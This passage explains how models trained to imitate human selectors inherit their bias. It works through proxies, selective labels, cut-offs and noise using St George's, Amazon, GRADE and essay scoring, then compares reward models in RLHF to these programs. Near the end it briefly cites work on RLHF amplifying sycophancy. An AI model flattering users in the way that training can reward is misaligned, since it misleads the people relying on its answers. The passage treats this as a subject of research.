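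The calculation is the same whether or not the selectors had a good reason for the 15 points. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the American employment regulator that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". If an employer had consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, they explained, a model trained on those decisions could learn to discriminate against women or Black applicants.

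### Removing the group field

Deleting the group field may not remove the bias, because the form may still contain a proxy for it. Suppose the proxy is a type of surname that 80 per cent of the group and 5 per cent of other applicants have, and that merit is unrelated to both the group and the proxy. The numbers for 1,000 applicants are as follows.

| | With the proxy | Without the proxy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
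| In the group | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Outside the group | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Points the selectors deducted | 160 × 15 = 2,400 | 40 × 15 = 600 | 3,000 |
| Average deduction | 12 | 0.75 | 3 |

The selectors never looked at the proxy, but on average they scored applicants who have it 12 points below their merit and applicants who lack it 0.75 points below. A model given the proxy but not the group fits the selectors' scores best by reproducing that difference, so the proxy gets a weight of −(12 − 0.75) = −11.25.

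The average gap between the groups is smaller than 11.25 points, because some members of the group lack the proxy and some other applicants have it. The group loses an average of 0.8 × 11.25 = 9 points through the proxy, and other applicants lose an average of 0.05 × 11.25, or about 0.6, which leaves a gap of about 8.4 points. Deleting the group field therefore removes a little under half of the original 15-point gap.

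It has also changed who loses points, though the total deduction is still 3,000. The 40 group members without the proxy now lose only 0.75 points each, while the 40 applicants outside the group who have it lose 12 each.

The weight of −11.25 is also the 15-point penalty multiplied by the difference in group membership between applicants with and without the proxy. Of the applicants with the proxy, 80 per cent belong to the group, compared with 5 per cent of those without it, and −15 × (0.80 − 0.05) = −11.25. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a swap test that changes every sign of an applicant's group. The score changes by the penalty in the labels multiplied by the change in the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to the group, plus any change the model would have shown if its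 labels had been unbiased. The second part is zero in the example because merit is unrelated to the proxy. The proof assumes that the penalty depends only on group and that the model fits its labels as well as its features allow.

### Adding more proxies

A real application contains many clues to an applicant's group. Suppose there are several proxies, each with the same 80 and 5 per cent rates, and that within each group, having one proxy makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another. Fitting a weighted sum then gives these results.

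| Number of proxies | Weight on each | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.25 | 8.4 |
| 2 | −7.2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | −5.3 | 11.9 |
| 5 | −3.5 | 13.0 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 13.9 |

The gap climbs towards 15 because several proxies together identify the group better than one does. Each weight also shrinks, so someone reading the weights would be more likely to notice a single weight of −11.25 than ten of −1.9, although the ten together do more harm.

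Deleting proxies one at a time also reduces the gap less than one might expect. If a builder deletes one of two proxies and refits the model, the weight on the other goes from −7.2 back to −11.25, and the gap falls only from 10.8 to 8.4. Setting the first proxy's weight to zero without refitting would leave a gap of 5.4. Dastin doesn't say whether Amazon refitted its models when it made them neutral towards the terms it had found.

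*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) measures how far a feature stands in for a sensitive trait by fitting the model with and without the trait and comparing the feature's weight. In the example with one proxy, the proxy's weight is zero when the model includes the trait and −11.25 when it doesn't, so the whole weight comes from standing in for the trait. The paper also notes that weights can depend on the fitting method. If two features carry the same information, ridge regression may split the weight equally between them, while lasso may give either one a weight of zero.

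Isley and colleagues measured how much real applications reveal about gender. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, left out the applicant's gender, and used a commercial language model to convert the résumés, essays, transcripts and reference letters into numbers. Given a random man and a random woman, a model using these numbers could tell which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. Swapping names, pronouns and other signs of gender changed the estimated probability that an applicant was male by 0.91 on average, so about nine tenths of any gender penalty in the labels would pass into the model. When they hid those signs instead, a model could still tell the man from the woman 81.3 per cent of the time.

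Anonymizing applications helps less when the remaining features correlate strongly with the traits removed. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulated thousands of hiring contests in which traits unrelated to merit affected who won. A model given those traits used them and mostly ignored other features correlated with them. When the team removed the traits, the model relied on the correlated features instead. With a correlation of 0.2 and very strong bias, anonymizing the files improved the model's choice of the best candidate by around 25 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8, anonymizing made almost no difference, although the team notes that correlations that high are very rare in real hiring data.

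Experiments with real records show a similar pattern. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in seven public datasets, then trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered records. One dataset records who earned more than $50,000, and its other features predict a person's sex very well. With the original labels, the model correctly classified high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Changing a fifth of the high-earning women's labels raised the difference to 21 points, and changing all of them raised it to 55. In the two datasets whose features were the weakest proxies for group membership, even changing all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

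### Why agreement hides the fault

A builder who tests a program by how often it agrees with the selectors will tend to prefer the biased version. At St George's, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or ethnicity. Suppose the human panel would have refused the same 60, and the number of interviews is fixed. A fair program would interview those 60 and turn away 60 people the panel had chosen, so it would disagree with the panel on 120 applicants, or 6 per cent. An exact copy of the panel would score 100 per cent on agreement, while a fair program that is otherwise identical would score 94. If the copy is imperfect and scores 93, the fair program could score about 87.

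The six-point difference is an upper estimate. It uses the Commission's highest figure, which was about the program and not the panel, and it assumes that the biased program agreed with the panel in all 120 cases. If the panel had sided with the fair program in 20 of them, the difference would be four points. If the school could have added 60 interviews, the difference would be three points. The calculation also counts verdicts, whereas the 90 to 95 per cent reported at St George's was probably a correlation between scores.

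A correlation doesn't reliably expose the fault either. In the example where selectors deduct 15 points from a fifth of the applicants, assume that merit has a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two thirds of applicants are within 15 points of the average. A program that measured merit perfectly and applied no penalty would have a correlation of 0.93 with the selectors' scores. A program with the full penalty and a moderate amount of random error could have the same correlation. The spread of merit is invented, so this is not an estimate for St George's, but it shows that either program could produce a figure between 90 and 95 per cent.

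Giving a model more information can bring its scores closer to the past selectors' scores but further from merit. In the example with one proxy, giving the model the proxy reduces its average squared error against the selectors' scores from 36 to 15.75. But its error against merit rises from zero to 20.25, leaving aside any deduction that is the same for everyone and so can't change the ranking. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) say that builders should exclude a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their example is using an applicant's neighbourhood to predict crime from arrest records, since arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

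Testing this on real people requires both the biased judgment and the true outcome for the same cases, and few datasets have both. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one that covers 856 school students. It contains people's predictions of how well the students would do, collected by other researchers, and the students' actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the human predictions and applied various methods for reducing differences between groups. The fairer models agreed less with the human predictions but predicted the actual results more accurately. Methods that scored best against the human predictions tended to do worse against the actual results. The dataset is small, but the result is direct evidence that ranking models by their agreement with human judgments can put them in the wrong order.

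Isley and colleagues found the same reversal in the master's applications. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, added an artificial advantage for men, and trained models on the altered scores. Models that used the full text matched the altered scores best. A model restricted to 396 criteria that the admissions staff considered relevant matched them less well but came closest to the original scores. The original scores may also have had faults, but the researchers knew exactly what advantage they had added.

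*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) argues that the trade-off researchers often describe between fairness and accuracy is false when people measure both against data they already believe to be biased. A fair model's measured accuracy then drops for every unfair decision it doesn't repeat.

### Samples with few members of a group

A model can also treat a group badly because its training data contain few of that group's members. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a firm with a few excellent older employees whose backgrounds differ from those of its excellent younger ones. Suppose 95 per cent of the firm's workers are young and their performance depends only on a qualification, while the other 5 per cent are older and their performance depends only on experience. If the two features are unrelated and have the same spread, a weighted sum fitted to everyone gives the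 qualification a weight of 0.95 and experience a weight of 0.05. Older applicants then get almost no credit for the experience that determines their performance, even if every label is accurate.

When the same features matter for both groups, a small sample does much less damage. Ceccon and colleagues removed members of the disadvantaged group from their training data without changing the labels, and found little effect in most of their eight comparisons. In the income data, removing 80 per cent of the women widened the gap only from 8 to 9 points. Removing all of them widened it to 21, about the same effect as changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women. They conclude that people have overstated the importance of underrepresentation and that biased labels do more harm.

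If the labels are biased, adding more members of the group to the training data can widen the gap. In the example with one proxy, suppose the group is 2 per cent of applicants, not 20. Only about a quarter of those with the proxy then belong to the group, so the fitted weight is −3.6 and the average gap is 2.7 points. If more of the group's applicants were added and the selectors still deducted 15 points from each, the model would learn to rely more on the proxy. This may help explain another of Ceccon and colleagues' results. When they had changed a fifth of the favourable labels, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the result is only suggestive.

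How a group came to be small also matters. If an employer lost half its records on women at random, the remaining women would have the same success rate. If it lost half the records of successful women but none of the unsuccessful ones, women's apparent odds of success would halve. Favier and colleagues show that such selective loss multiplies a group's odds by the same factor whatever the applicants' other features. In the second case, a woman with a true chance of 50 per cent would appear to have had a 33 per cent chance, and a model with good proxies for sex would reproduce the difference.

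### Outcomes missing for rejected applicants

Using later outcomes as labels avoids copying the selectors' verdicts directly, but the selectors still decided which applicants would have outcomes to record. Suppose a school admitted members of one group only if their exam mark was at least 8, and everybody else if it was at least 6. It knows how other students with marks of 6 and 7 turned out, but it has no results for group members with those marks. A model that treats applicants with equal marks alike can still make a reasonable guess about them. But if the builders record rejected applicants as failures, they put the selectors' penalty back into the labels.

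The missing outcomes can also bias a model in favour of the disfavoured group. If selectors also relied on impressions that nobody recorded, the group members they admitted may have been better than their files suggest, because they had to meet a higher standard. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an example in which two groups are equally good, but selectors admit the top 10 per cent by their own biased scores. Admitted members of the disfavoured group then have an average 34 per cent chance of success, compared with 18 per cent for the favoured group. A model trained on those students' results could therefore overrate the disfavoured group as a whole.

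Tests that use only accepted people have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure the disparity between groups among accepted people alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending programs in which tests on approved borrowers gave a misleading picture of accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

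Repeated training can make the gap in the records permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a program accepts only one type of applicant and everyone it accepts succeeds. Retraining on those successes pushes the weight on that type as high as the method permits. The program gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done, so retraining on its own records can't correct it.

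Models that copy first-screening decisions mostly avoid this problem, but a model that copies interviewers still has it, because interviewers score only the applicants who reached an interview.

### Cut-offs

When selection uses a cut-off, a penalty doesn't change the result for applicants far above or below it, but those just above it lose their places. Suppose merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the cut-off is a fixed score. The table shows how many members of a penalized group pass, compared with equally good applicants without the penalty.

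| No penalty | 3-point penalty | 15-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 16% |
| 25% | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

With a 3-point penalty, the group loses about a sixth of its places when half of the other applicants pass, but about a third when only 5 per cent do. The effect grows because most people who pass a high cut-off pass it narrowly. In the master's applications, where most applicants scored between 10 and 17, Isley and colleagues added a 5-point average advantage for men. When they admitted the top 20 per cent of the model's ranking, the share of women fell to effectively zero. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women.

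The type of cut-off, a score or a number of places, determines whether a penalty also affects other applicants. Arbuzov explains that fewer people pass a fixed score when the pool's scores fall, whereas selection for a fixed number of places depends only on the order of the scores. A penalty therefore leaves places empty under a fixed score, but under a fixed number of places, another applicant replaces each one it excludes. The agreement calculation counted both changes, which is why it had 120 changed decisions rather than 60.

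A cut-off can also make a program harsher than the people it copies. Suppose that among equal numbers of borderline men and women with identical qualifications, the selectors interviewed 55 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women. A model that can identify sex may estimate those probabilities correctly. If the program then interviews everyone with a probability of at least 50 per cent, it interviews all of the men and none of the women. It agrees with the selectors in 55 per cent of these cases, while a program that interviewed everyone would agree in 50 per cent. The program that excludes every woman therefore scores higher on the agreement test.

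### Which routes fit St George's and Amazon

At St George's, the labels already contained a penalty, and the program had explicit entries for sex and ethnicity. A cut-off then turned lost points into lost interviews. *A Blot on the Profession* says the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. The panel had graded the applicants, and Franglen was trying to match those grades, so the result can be explained without missing outcomes or a shortage of minority applicants. He also wrote the rules by hand, so deleting the two penalties would not have made the program shift them onto other details, though any other rules that disadvantaged the same applicants would have remained.

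In Amazon's hiring models, the word "women's" and the names of two women's colleges were proxies for gender. How the bias entered the models depends on the labels used to train them, which remain unknown. If the labels were past hiring decisions, they could have passed on a penalty against women, as in the surname example. If they came from the résumés of existing engineers, the models would have had few successful women to learn from and no evidence about how rejected women would have performed. A strict cut-off, such as the five résumés out of 100 that Amazon hoped for, could have added to the harm.

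Isley and colleagues suggest another possibility, which doesn't require biased labels. If the models lacked some information relevant to the job, and that information was correlated with sex, the models could have used words associated with women in its place. In the surname example, suppose that applicants with the proxy were also 5 points worse on some skill the form didn't record. The proxy's weight would be −16.25, of which −5 had nothing to do with the selectors' penalty. The team found signs of this in their own data. Before they added any advantage for men, the model built from the application text scored an applicant about 0.6 points lower as a man than as a woman, although the estimate was imprecise. The officers' scores showed no significant difference between men and women once the team had accounted for the 396 criteria, so the text-based model had apparently learned to use gender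 in place of information it lacked.

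## Can a copy judge better than the people it copies?

A model that reproduces its selectors' bias may still make better decisions than they do, because selectors are also inconsistent and a fixed model isn't. Franglen hoped to remove inconsistency at St George's, and studies since the 1960s suggest this was reasonable. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) call the slogan in their title folk wisdom and prove that, under some conditions, a model trained on the results of biased decisions will favour the group that people disfavoured.

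### Merit, shared bias and noise

One reader's score for an applicant can be written as a sum:

score = merit + shared bias + noise

Shared bias is the error that all the readers make about this applicant in the same direction. Noise is the error peculiar to one reader on one occasion, and it averages zero. If n readers score the applicant independently and the school takes the mean, every score contains the same merit and shared bias, so the mean does too. The noise partly cancels. If one reader's noise has variance σ² (its average squared size), the sum of n independent noises has variance nσ². Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has a noise variance of σ²/n.

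Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, and every reader deducts 15 points from members of one group, as in the earlier example. The table shows how often the better of two applicants gets the higher score when the true difference between them is 10 points.

| Readers averaged | Standard deviation of the noise | Neither applicant penalized | Only the better applicant penalized |
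|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 6 | 88% | 28% |
| 16 | 3 | 99% | 12% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Averaging makes the comparison almost perfect when neither applicant belongs to the group. But a strong applicant from the group does worse as the number of readers rises, because only luck could outweigh the penalty. A school that looked only at overall accuracy would still see a large improvement. If the group makes up a fifth of applicants, the average squared error over all applicants with n readers is 0.2 × 225 + 144/n, which falls from 189 with one reader to 54 with sixteen.

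Fitting a model reduces noise, much as averaging does, without requiring sixteen people to read every file. One reader's bad mood over one application hardly changes a weight that depends on thousands of past scores. For a weighted sum fitted by least squares, the share of the noise variance that remains in the fitted scores is, on average, the number of weights divided by the number of past cases. With 20 weights and 2,000 cases, 1 per cent remains.

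Whether an error counts as shared depends on whom the model copies. If only one reader in five deducts the 15 points, and the school assigns files at random, a model of the whole panel learns the average deduction of 3 points. It then deducts 3 points from every member of the group, including the four fifths whose files would have gone to a fair reader. A model of the prejudiced reader alone would deduct all 15 points.

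### Models of clinicians and of an admissions committee

Psychologists were comparing judges with models of those judges well before St George's had a program. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's results on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly one or the other, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

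Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scale scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 models matched the diagnoses more closely than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72 per cent of comparisons.

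The improvement was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to one of 0.31. Goldberg used an existing formula to show where it came from:

- judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)
- model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and it averaged 0.77. Rₑ measures how closely the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and it was 0.46. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, which averaged 0.68. C measures any skill the judge has that a weighted sum can't express, such as recognizing an informative combination of scales, and it averaged only 0.08.

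The typical model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the typical psychologist, the first part of the formula gives 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second part adds about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model raised accuracy by about 0.07 because the model applies the same weights every time, but lost the roughly 0.05 that came from the psychologist's skill.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and a model fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model could remove little more, and it still lost the skill it couldn't capture. A weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses instead of the ratings reached 0.46. Most of the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 comes from a shared bias, because the psychologists as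 a group gave some scales the wrong weights. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", a model of the judges will weight that information badly too.

Even the small gain is open to some doubt. The study measured accuracy against another clinician's diagnosis, and Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient groups as uncontaminated, presumably because staff elsewhere had seen the questionnaire before making the diagnosis. In the largest of those three groups, with 181 patients, the typical model did worse than its psychologist, at 0.13 against 0.20. It did better in the two smaller groups.

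Robyn Dawes made the same comparison for a graduate admissions committee in 1971. According to his abstract, reproduced in *Model vs Expert*, a web list of such studies, a weighted sum of the information the committee considered predicted graduate success better than the committee did. A weighted sum could also represent the committee's judgments, and this copy predicted success better than the committee too. Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013) quotes a passage in which Dawes reports that two of the conventional variables each predicted success better alone than the committee did. He concluded that the committee's attempt to assess other qualities "decreases rather than increases the validity of its judgments".

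The committee may have been somewhat better than this suggests. Dawes could measure graduate success only for people who became graduate students, after the committee had removed the applicants it thought weakest, and any judge looks worse when tested only on the cases it rated highly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, draw a more modest lesson from the same study, that a formula could have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants the committee rejected without losing anyone it accepted. That would have saved a great deal of reading, though the 55 per cent measures only agreement with the committee.

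Copying a judge may not be necessary. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that weighted sums with random weights also predicted better than real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. People still had to choose sensible features and know, for instance, that a higher exam mark was better. Beyond that, consistency seems to have mattered more than the exact weights. These results are good evidence for using a formula, but weaker evidence that the judges' weights were worth copying.

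### Noise in past decisions

Goldberg and Dawes treated noise as an error to remove. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a second role for it. An inconsistent screener sometimes interviews people whom a consistent one would always reject, and the company then finds out how good they are.

Cowgill studied a large company that was hiring software engineers at one location. The company had trained a program on several hundred thousand résumés from the previous four years to predict which applicants had received a job offer. About 40,000 people applied during the experiment, and the program flagged roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 per cent. Half of them, chosen at random, went straight to interview, while the usual human screeners reviewed the rest. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

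The screeners chose about half of the flagged applicants on their own. Roughly another 30 per cent were interviewed because of the program, and the remaining fifth withdrew. Of those interviewed only because of the program, 37 per cent received an offer. Cowgill reports that they were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview than applicants whom both the program and the screeners had chosen. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and those hired were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the code they added and deleted. The gains came from unconventional applicants, especially those from less prestigious colleges and those without a referral or previous experience. The program also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

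This could happen because of the label. The program predicted whether an applicant received an offer, which required a screener to choose the applicant and then an interview panel to approve. Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses between a strong type of applicant, 60 per cent of whom would pass the interview, and a weak type, 30 per cent of whom would. The screener is biased towards the weak type but sometimes picks the strong type because of mood or fatigue. Anyone who isn't interviewed is recorded as having received no offer.

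| How often the screener picks the strong type | Strong applicants with an offer | Weak applicants with an offer | Type the program picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Weak |
| 25% of the time | 15% | 22.5% | Weak |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Strong |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 15% | Strong |

The program switches to picking the strong type when the screener picks it more than a third of the time. Below that level the program never picks the strong type, so it does worse than a screener who picks it a quarter of the time. If the strong type passed 90 per cent of interviews instead of 60, the break-even point would fall to a quarter, so the larger the gap in pass rates between the types, the less noise is needed to correct the prejudice. Cowgill proves general versions of both results, and adds that a program trained this way can't be completely free of the bias unless the screeners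 had picked at random.

This would not work for a program that copied only the screener's choices. A screener who picks the strong type 40 per cent of the time picks the weak type 60 per cent of the time, so the program would always pick the weak type. The interviewers' decisions corrected this. But if the interviewers had approved fewer than half of the strong applicants who deserved to pass, the program would have picked the weak type however noisy the screener was.

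Cowgill also assumes in the model that the screeners' inconsistency is unrelated to how good an applicant is. Cowgill writes in the introduction that the strongest effects came from applicants whom screeners rarely chose and judged inconsistently. But the section headed "Role of Noise" is empty in the March 2020 draft, and Cowgill's CV lists the study as a working paper. The experiment is strong evidence that one company's program chose better than its screeners, but the evidence that noise was the reason is much weaker.

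The study also explains why a program's weights may not show which applicants it helps. A program can give inexperience a negative weight and still get more inexperienced people hired, if the screeners it replaces penalized inexperience more heavily. Cowgill found that the weights and the program's effects on hiring often differed in sign.

### When selection reverses the bias

Rambachan and Roth's argument depends on the screeners knowing something useful that is missing from the data, whereas in Cowgill's model everything missing from the data is noise. Rambachan and Roth's argument also requires that the screeners set a higher bar for one group and that the program learns only from the people who were selected. Arbuzov's example of a college that overrated the disfavoured group had the same structure.

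Suppose a manager interviews applicants with identical résumés. Half make a good impression and would succeed in the job 80 per cent of the time, while the other half would succeed 40 per cent of the time. These proportions are the same in every group, so each group's average success rate is 60 per cent. The manager hires anyone with at least a 40 per cent chance of success, but requires at least 60 per cent from members of one group. Nobody records the interview impressions. What a program learns about these résumés depends on the label it is trained to predict.

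| What the program predicts | Other applicants | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only people hired | 60% | 80% |
| The manager's decision to hire | 100% | 50% |
| Being hired and succeeding, with everyone else counted as a failure | 60% | 40% |

In the first row, the group looks better than it is because the prejudiced manager hired only its most impressive members. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal* and prove that a more prejudiced manager produces a program more favourable to the group. They prove the opposite for the labels in the other two rows. An imitation model belongs in the second row, so the folk wisdom was right about the St George's program.

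Cowgill's program used the label in the third row, and Cowgill found that such a program can reduce bias. This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth, who compare programs trained on more and less prejudiced people, while Cowgill compares a program with the people who supplied its data. When the screener in the earlier example picks the strong type 40 per cent of the time, the records understate that type's advantage, at 24 to 18 per cent instead of 60 to 30. The program inherits some of the screener's bias, but it still picks the strong type every time, more often than the screener did.

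Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on police records from New York City. Between 2008 and 2013, officers made more than 350,000 searches of people they had stopped in the street, and recorded whether they found contraband. The researchers hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from their programs, to represent information that a selector has but the data lack. They then removed some searches to simulate officers with varying degrees of prejudice against African Americans deciding whom to search. As the simulated prejudice grew, a program trained on the remaining searches to predict contraband put fewer African Americans in the half it rated riskier, while programs that predicted whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, put more African Americans in that half.

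The people and searches were real but the prejudice was simulated, so the result doesn't show how often reversal happens in practice. Reversal also requires a fair measure of success. Whether a search finds contraband is fairly objective, unless officers plant or overlook it, but a prejudiced manager may also write prejudiced performance reviews. If the program can't tell who belongs to the group, directly or through proxies, the gap between groups can grow or shrink.

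A reversal can still be inaccurate. The 80 per cent in the first row is wrong by 20 points. An employer who relied on it would favour the group over equally good applicants, and some of the people it hired would do worse than it expected.

### GRADE and automated essay scoring

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used an imitation model called GRADE to help choose doctoral students. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe fitting it to the committee's decisions on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. In the 2013 season it scored 588 new applicants from 0 to 5. Faculty read the files with middling scores in full and only quickly checked those at the top and bottom, which cut estimated review time by 74 per cent.

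GRADE predicted 87.1 per cent of that season's decisions correctly, while rejecting everybody would have matched 84.4 per cent. GRADE's score was within 0.2 points of a human reviewer's on 40 per cent of files, less often than human reviewers came that close to each other (50.3 per cent). Waters and Miikkulainen don't compare its scores with students' later performance, so we can't tell from their results whether it judged better than the committee, as Dawes's model had.

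Even the 40 per cent may make the program look better than it was, since the reviewers could see its score before giving their own. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who judged the flagged applicants independently agreed with the program on 60 per cent of those who hadn't withdrawn, while screeners who knew its recommendation agreed on 85 per cent. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, objected to GRADE on these grounds, telling Inside Higher Ed that a reader who knows the algorithm has turned someone down will inevitably look at the file differently. The University of Texas at Austin, which had used GRADE, said in its defence that at least one person had looked at every application.

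Waters and Miikkulainen also included applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin among GRADE's candidate features, and all three got a weight of zero. They took this as a sign that the committee had decided on academic merit. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their fitting method is designed to set a feature's weight to zero unless the feature improves predictions enough, and only 58 of the 427 features kept any weight. One of the heaviest weights was on the past success rate of applicants from the same university, which could have been a proxy for gender, as the names of two women's colleges were in Amazon's models. Critics raised this possibility when the program became widely known in 2020. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between groups.

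By then the department had stopped using GRADE. On 1 December 2020 it tweeted that it was aware of "the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems like GRADE", according to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database. The university later said the program had become too difficult to maintain. Its creators defended it by saying they had built it to replicate the committee, not to improve on it.

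Programs that score essays are also imitation models, usually fitted to marks from trained human readers, and researchers have checked them more carefully for differences between groups. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared the two kinds of score by gender, ethnicity and country. The program e-rater's average marks for some demographic groups differed noticeably from human readers' marks on essays for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate applicants, before the test was revised in 2012. The testing company used e-rater only to check the human mark, so these differences did not lower anyone's result.

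Newer scoring programs need the same check. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained a language model on human scores for students' persuasive essays. The model's scores agreed strongly with the human scores. Kwako and Ormerod then compared scores by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English.

Like other tests of agreement, these comparisons don't reveal a bias that the program shares with the human readers. If the readers mark one group's essays 3 points too low, a program that does the same will show no difference from them. A program that marks the essays only 1 point too low will differ from the readers by 2 points, and may look like the faulty one.

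### When a copy improves on its judges

The formula for merit, bias and noise shows roughly when copying is worthwhile. For a member of the penalized group, one reader's average squared error is the shared bias squared plus the noise variance, or 225 + 144 = 369 in the example with 12 points of noise. A copy removes nearly all the noise but loses whatever the reader noticed that the features don't record. If that loss is typically 5 points, and unrelated to the other errors, the copy's average squared error is 225 + 25 = 250. This makes the copy more accurate than one reader but less accurate than the average of sixteen readers, which has a squared error of 225 + 9 = 234. Goldberg found the same order, with the averaged psychologists most accurate, then the typical model, then the typical psychologist.

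The 225 for shared bias appears in all three totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Whether a copy beats its judges depends on how inconsistent they are and how much they know that the copy doesn't. A copy can beat its judges, as most of Goldberg's did, and still have all of their shared bias.

Copying works best where judges are erratic, have different prejudices and rely mostly on information already on the form. It works badly where they are consistent, or where they see something important that nobody writes down. To reduce a bias that all the judges share, a program needs information from another source, such as the interviewers' verdicts in Cowgill's experiment or a fair record of how people did in the job. The St George's program had only the panel's gradings to match. It reduced the selectors' inconsistency, but it also removed the chance that a lenient or distracted reader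 would overlook a non-European name.

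## How far does a reward model resemble these programs?

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between AI outputs, much as Franglen fitted his program to the panel's gradings, so a reward model is also an imitation model. The procedures differ most in how the scores are used. St George's used its scores to sort application forms, whereas developers use theirs to change the system that writes the outputs.

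### From a rater's choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, meaning a request a user had typed, a rater ranked between four and nine AI-written outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

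A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater will choose output A over output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. The gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A.

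A computer fits the rewards by minimizing a *loss*. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is largest when the model confidently predicted the other answer. Suppose six raters out of ten choose A. The average loss is 0.693 if the rewards are equal and 0.927 if A is ahead by 2. It is lowest, at 0.673, when A is ahead by ln(6/4), or about 0.405. At that gap, the model gives A a 60% probability, which matches the raters' split. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards. A reward on its own therefore has no natural cut-off, unlike a score that decides who gets an interview.

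The developers then train another model on the rewards. This model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also penalized the writing model for moving too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes this way of fitting rewards as standard in modern training. Each part has a counterpart at St George's.

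| St George's | Reward model |
|---|---|
| An application form | A prompt and an output |
| The panel's grading | A rater's choice between two outputs |
| Franglen's adjustments to the rules | A computer's adjustments to reduce the loss |
| The 90 to 95 per cent match with the panel | The share of raters' choices the model predicts |
| Interviews for applicants past the cut-off | Training another model to earn high rewards |

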